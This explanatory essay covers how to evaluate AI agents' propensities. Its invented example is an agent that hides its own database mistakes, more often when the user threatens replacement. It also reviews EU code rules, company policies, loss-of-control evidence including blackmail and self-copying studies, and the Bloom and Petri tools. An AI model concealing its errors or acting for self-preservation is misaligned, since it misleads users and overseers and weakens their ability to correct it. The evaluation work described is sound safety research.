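The agent did not hide a single mistake in the 600 programming tasks of the company's existing test suite. But in nearly all of these tasks, a program checks the code after the agent has stopped, so the agent never learns that it got something wrong. A search of the transcripts finds only four runs in which the agent saw evidence of its own mistake while it could still tell the user. It reported all four, but an agent that hides about half of the mistakes it notices would still report all four in about one test out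 of 16.

### Defining the trait and listing the options

The evaluator first defines the trait in writing. The agent shows the trait if it tells the user, unprompted and before the job ends, about a mistake of its own that it has noticed and that still affects somebody. This definition excludes mistakes the agent never notices, which are a matter of skill, and typing errors it corrects a moment later.

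The evaluator then writes ten scenarios in which the trait should show. In one, the user asks the agent to remove duplicate customers from a database and then make a table of monthly totals. The obvious rule is to delete entries that share a surname and an email address, but this also deletes real customers, such as couples who share an email account. The agent later has to compare its totals with a finance sheet, and they fall short. By then an automatic job has sent the shortened list to the billing team, so the user needs to know about the mistake even if the agent restores the customers.

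The evaluator next lists what the agent can do at that point. It can say nothing, repair the database quietly, adjust the totals to match, mention the mistake in its final message, write to the user at once, or stop and explain. If the test accepted only a finished table, every agent would look secretive. The honest options also have to work, so an agent that stops to explain should not receive automatic messages telling it to continue. Agents in ImpossibleBench received such messages until Zhong and colleagues added an exit. The evaluator also decides in advance that a comment buried in the code does not count as a report, because the user is unlikely to read it.

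### Counting opportunities and varying the reason to stay silent

The agent attempts each scenario eight times in each of three versions, for a total of 240 runs. The versions differ only in how much the agent might lose by admitting a mistake, and none of them suggests hiding one.

| What the user has written | Runs | Mistake made and exposed | Agent noticed | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
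| Nothing about deadlines or consequences | 80 | 61 | 52 | 0 |
| The table is due in an hour | 80 | 58 | 49 | 2 |
| One more mistake and we change to another tool | 80 | 60 | 50 | 9 |

In the remaining runs, the agent avoided the mistake or never opened the comparison that would have exposed it, so they provide no evidence about reporting. Under the threat to change tools, the agent kept quiet about 9 of the 50 mistakes it noticed, or 18 per cent. Dividing by all 80 runs would give 11 per cent, and pooling the three versions would give under 5 per cent.

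To find out whether the agent noticed a mistake, the evaluator copies each run at its end and asks the copy, without giving it tools, whether anything went wrong, so the question cannot influence the original run. But the question may prompt the copy to notice a mistake the agent missed, so this method can overstate how often the agent noticed. The agent's written reasoning is a stricter check. Here it mentions the mistake in 9 of the 11 unreported cases, so at most two might be oversights.

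The evaluator should publish all the columns, because leaving out runs can bias the results. If the threat had made the agent less willing to open the finance sheet, the count would have excluded the most revealing runs. That is unlikely here, because the figures in the third column are similar.

### Checking the test and stating the claim

The evaluator also runs a copy of the agent trained to keep quiet about its mistakes, and a control trained for the same amount of time on the same jobs to always report its mistakes. In the version without deadlines or threats, the first copy fails to report 31 of the 48 mistakes it notices and the control fails to report 2 of 51, so the new test can detect the trait. On the old suite, the first copy hides two mistakes in 600 tasks and the control hides none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

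A person who hasn't seen the scores then reads all 11 transcripts with an unreported mistake and a random sample of the others. The sample can reveal cases where a scorer accepted a vague remark such as "some records were cleaned up" as a report.

If the 52 opportunities were independent, a result of 0 out of 52 would put an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the true rate. But they come from ten scenarios, with about five opportunities in each. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 within a scenario, they provide about as much information as 37 independent opportunities, and the bound rises to 8 per cent.

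A weak report of the company's evidence would read:

> The agent concealed no mistakes in 600 coding tasks.

A strong one would read:

> In ten kinds of database job, the agent reported all 52 mistakes it noticed when the user mentioned no consequences. That result is consistent with leaving out up to 8 per cent of them. When the user threatened to change tools, the agent reported 41 of 50. A copy trained to stay silent reported 17 of 48 without the threat.

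Both sentences are true, but the company can learn what would have happened if the agent had been secretive only from the longer one. Even that sentence doesn't explain why the agent stayed silent nine times. The agent may have been protecting its position, or it may have taken the threat to mean that the user didn't want bad news. The company also can't use the sentence to calculate a single rate for the agent's daily work, because nobody knows how often real users make such threats.

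### Best performance and typical choices

The company might also ask whether the agent can find its own mistakes. To test that capability, the evaluator can give the agent more time, automatic checks, several attempts and a hint that something is wrong.

The same help would spoil the test of reporting. If the instructions said to double-check everything and admit every error, a high rate of reporting would show only that the agent follows instructions. To measure a propensity, the evaluator uses ordinary instructions and tools, and counts every run instead of the best of several. Elicitation is still useful for confirming that the agent noticed the mistake, so the evaluator asks a copy of the agent about it after the original run has finished.

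A propensity test can still include pressure, as long as the evaluator reports the result for each level of pressure separately. The 18 per cent figure describes the agent's behaviour under a threat and would be misleading as a description of its usual behaviour.

### What the EU code and company policies require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed official requirements. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk. The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcement.

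Developers who sign the code must evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. They must use state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk of eliciting too little and the risk that the model deceives them. At a minimum, their elicitation must match both what relevant misusers could achieve and the tools and supporting programs the model is likely to have in use. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, among other things.

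These rules suit capability tests better than propensity tests. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects so that evaluators can measure their full range. Enhancing a propensity is useful for showing how far evaluators can push a model, but it doesn't show what the model usually does. The requirement to match the expected use suits propensity tests better.

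Developers must also report how they ran and scored each evaluation and how they elicited the model, along with at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs. The required details do not include the number of opportunities. If one run in 50 contains an opportunity, five random samples have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Developers must add any transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and the EU's AI Office can ask for more samples, but neither rule reliably helps when every transcript looks harmless. Developers could also report how many runs contained an opportunity and draw the five samples from those runs.

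Published reports have focused on help that raises capability scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's requirements with what eight developers disclosed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, it lists flexible limits on output length in hacking tests and results from five attempts per question in tests about weapons of mass destruction.

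Company policies are less specific about elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes full elicitation of capabilities among the features that such policies share. The exact commitments vary:

- **Google DeepMind.** Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators seek to use appropriate supporting programs and computing power. The company concedes that others may put much more effort into elicitation than it does, and therefore calls for conservative evaluations. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to try much harder.
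- **Anthropic.** The first version of the company's policy, from 2023, set aside 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation. Anthropic replaced this in 2024 with a general duty to match the likely efforts of adversaries. The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no specific rule on elicitation, but requires regular risk reports that document capability and alignment evaluations.
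- **OpenAI.** According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company treats any one-time elicitation of a capability as a lower bound. It combines cheap, frequent tests with rarer and more rigorous ones.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, too, a release decision can depend on a low score. The company deems a model's risk acceptable for release if the model reaches none of its defined capability levels. If a model has reached the lower of two levels concerning AI research and misalignment, one way to justify release is to judge that it is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm. Both judgements rely on a negative finding, which a test could produce for any model if it gave the model no opportunity to show the relevant capability or propensity.

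### How good is the evidence on loss of control?

Loss of control is one of the four risks that signatories to the EU code must always assess. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They define loss of control as a state in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

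Three of the researchers independently rated each study on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote:

- **Construct validity.** Does the evaluation measure the property, or something that resembles it?
- **Content validity.** Does it cover all the important aspects of the property?
- **External validity.** Do the findings apply outside the test? This includes whether the models and tasks were representative, whether the elicitation was suitable, and whether awareness of the test could have affected the results.

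Each kind of validity was rated "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". If any rating was "insufficient", the study's evidence was labelled speculative. If most ratings were "reasonable", the property was labelled highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the direction of the findings. If most were "proceed with caution", it was labelled weakly plausible or weakly implausible. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk.

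The review contains 25 assessments because some studies covered several properties. It rated none of them "reasonable" for external validity. It found six of the eight properties weakly plausible and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible. The evidence on autonomous replication was contradictory. Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", and say they chose "weakly" because of flaws in the studies, not because of negative results.

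They found missing options among those flaws. They note that in Anthropic's blackmail study, harmful action was the only choice that preserved the model's goal, so the test may have elicited problem-solving instead of self-preservation.

Their scoring rules have a weakness in handling negative results. Only one assessment received a "highly" label, and it was negative. It concerned a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, in which models failed tests of situational awareness. The study was rated "reasonable" for construct and content validity but received only a cautionary rating for external validity, which includes elicitation. Poor elicitation can explain a failure but not a success, so doubts about it should count more heavily against a negative capability result, but the rules treat positive and negative results alike.

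Newer results give another reason to treat that finding with care. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and in UK AISI's study a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Uuk and colleagues warn that weak evidence about older systems does not limit what newer ones can do. They also think high external validity may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers cannot create fully realistic conditions for them. For example, a fully realistic test of self-copying would give a model a real chance to copy itself onto the open internet.

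### Cost, endless situations and lost realism

The full procedure takes a lot of work, and not every test justifies it. Anthropic points out that evaluations take a long time to develop and can soon become obsolete, because test material ends up in the training data of new models or because models outgrow the test. The most useful step, counting opportunities in existing transcripts, is also one of the easiest because it requires no new runs. In the invented example, it would have shown at once that 596 of the 600 tasks were irrelevant. Evaluators can also plant a trait with instructions instead of training, as Huang and colleagues did with very few resources to check their scoring guide. Training a planted copy makes more sense when a low score will help to decide whether to release a model.

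No evaluator can test every situation in which an agent might hide a mistake, so the company can choose scenarios from the work its agent does most often and the work where silence would do the most harm. It can also set aside two of the ten scenarios and use the other eight to predict how often the agent will stay silent in those two. A good prediction is modest evidence that the result extends to similar jobs. If the prediction fails badly, the evaluator should report each kind of job separately and investigate what makes them different.

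The strongest objection to making the opportunity easier to notice is that it makes the test less realistic. A real finance sheet rarely comes with a message naming the missing customers. The evaluator can run one version with such a message and one that shows only the difference in the totals. Suppose the agent notices the mistake in 95 per cent of runs with the message and 80 per cent without it, but reports the same share of the mistakes it notices. The message has then made the test more efficient without obviously changing the agent's willingness to report. If the agent reports a larger share with the message, the message may have nudged it to report, and the version without the message is the better guide to ordinary work.

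### Letting a model write the scenarios

Language models can now write test scenarios far faster than people can, which lowers the cost of testing and widens its coverage. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, explores a model's behaviour through long conversations with simulated users and tools. It can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try another approach, which makes it better suited to discovering behaviours than to measuring how common they are.

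Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe Bloom, a companion tool for measurement. A researcher describes a behaviour, then one model interprets the description, another invents scenarios, a third simulates the user and the tools, and a fourth scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The team used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, with three suites of 100 runs for each model and behaviour. Designing and generating these tests took only a few days.

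They also checked Bloom on planted traits, using instructions to give models ten unusual habits. They ran 50 scenarios on each altered model and on the same model without the instructions. The scores clearly separated the two for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a habit that somebody has described to it, but weaker evidence about habits that nobody has thought to describe.

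The results depend heavily on which models play the user and the tools. On a planted habit called "increasing pep", the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 played those parts, but by only one point when GPT-5 played them in the same scenarios. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit was barely present. Gupta and colleagues recommend publishing the full settings with every result.

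Bloom's main measure is the share of all runs that score 7 or more, so a run that never gave the model an opportunity counts the same as one in which the model held back. The scoring model can also rate other qualities of a transcript, so an evaluator could have it rate whether the model had a real opportunity and noticed it. Many runs may also be variations on a few ideas. At one setting, 50 runs come from only ten basic scenarios, so they need the same correction as the ten database jobs.

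The model that plays the user tries to bring out the behaviour and can stop once it succeeds, so the resulting rate applies to conversations that push towards it. To test typical choices, the evaluator can instruct the simulated user to act like an ordinary customer, and check how the simulated conversations differ from real ones.

Other tools search directly for failures. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) found hundreds of tasks on which leading models fail systematically, about ten times as many as earlier work. In one case, o3-mini was prone to making things up when the conversation repeated false statements. The failure rate on these tasks would mean little, because the search selected them for failure. The tasks are more useful as a source of situations a human author might not have considered. An evaluator can work out what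 the failures have in common, write new scenarios with the same feature, and measure the failure rate on those.
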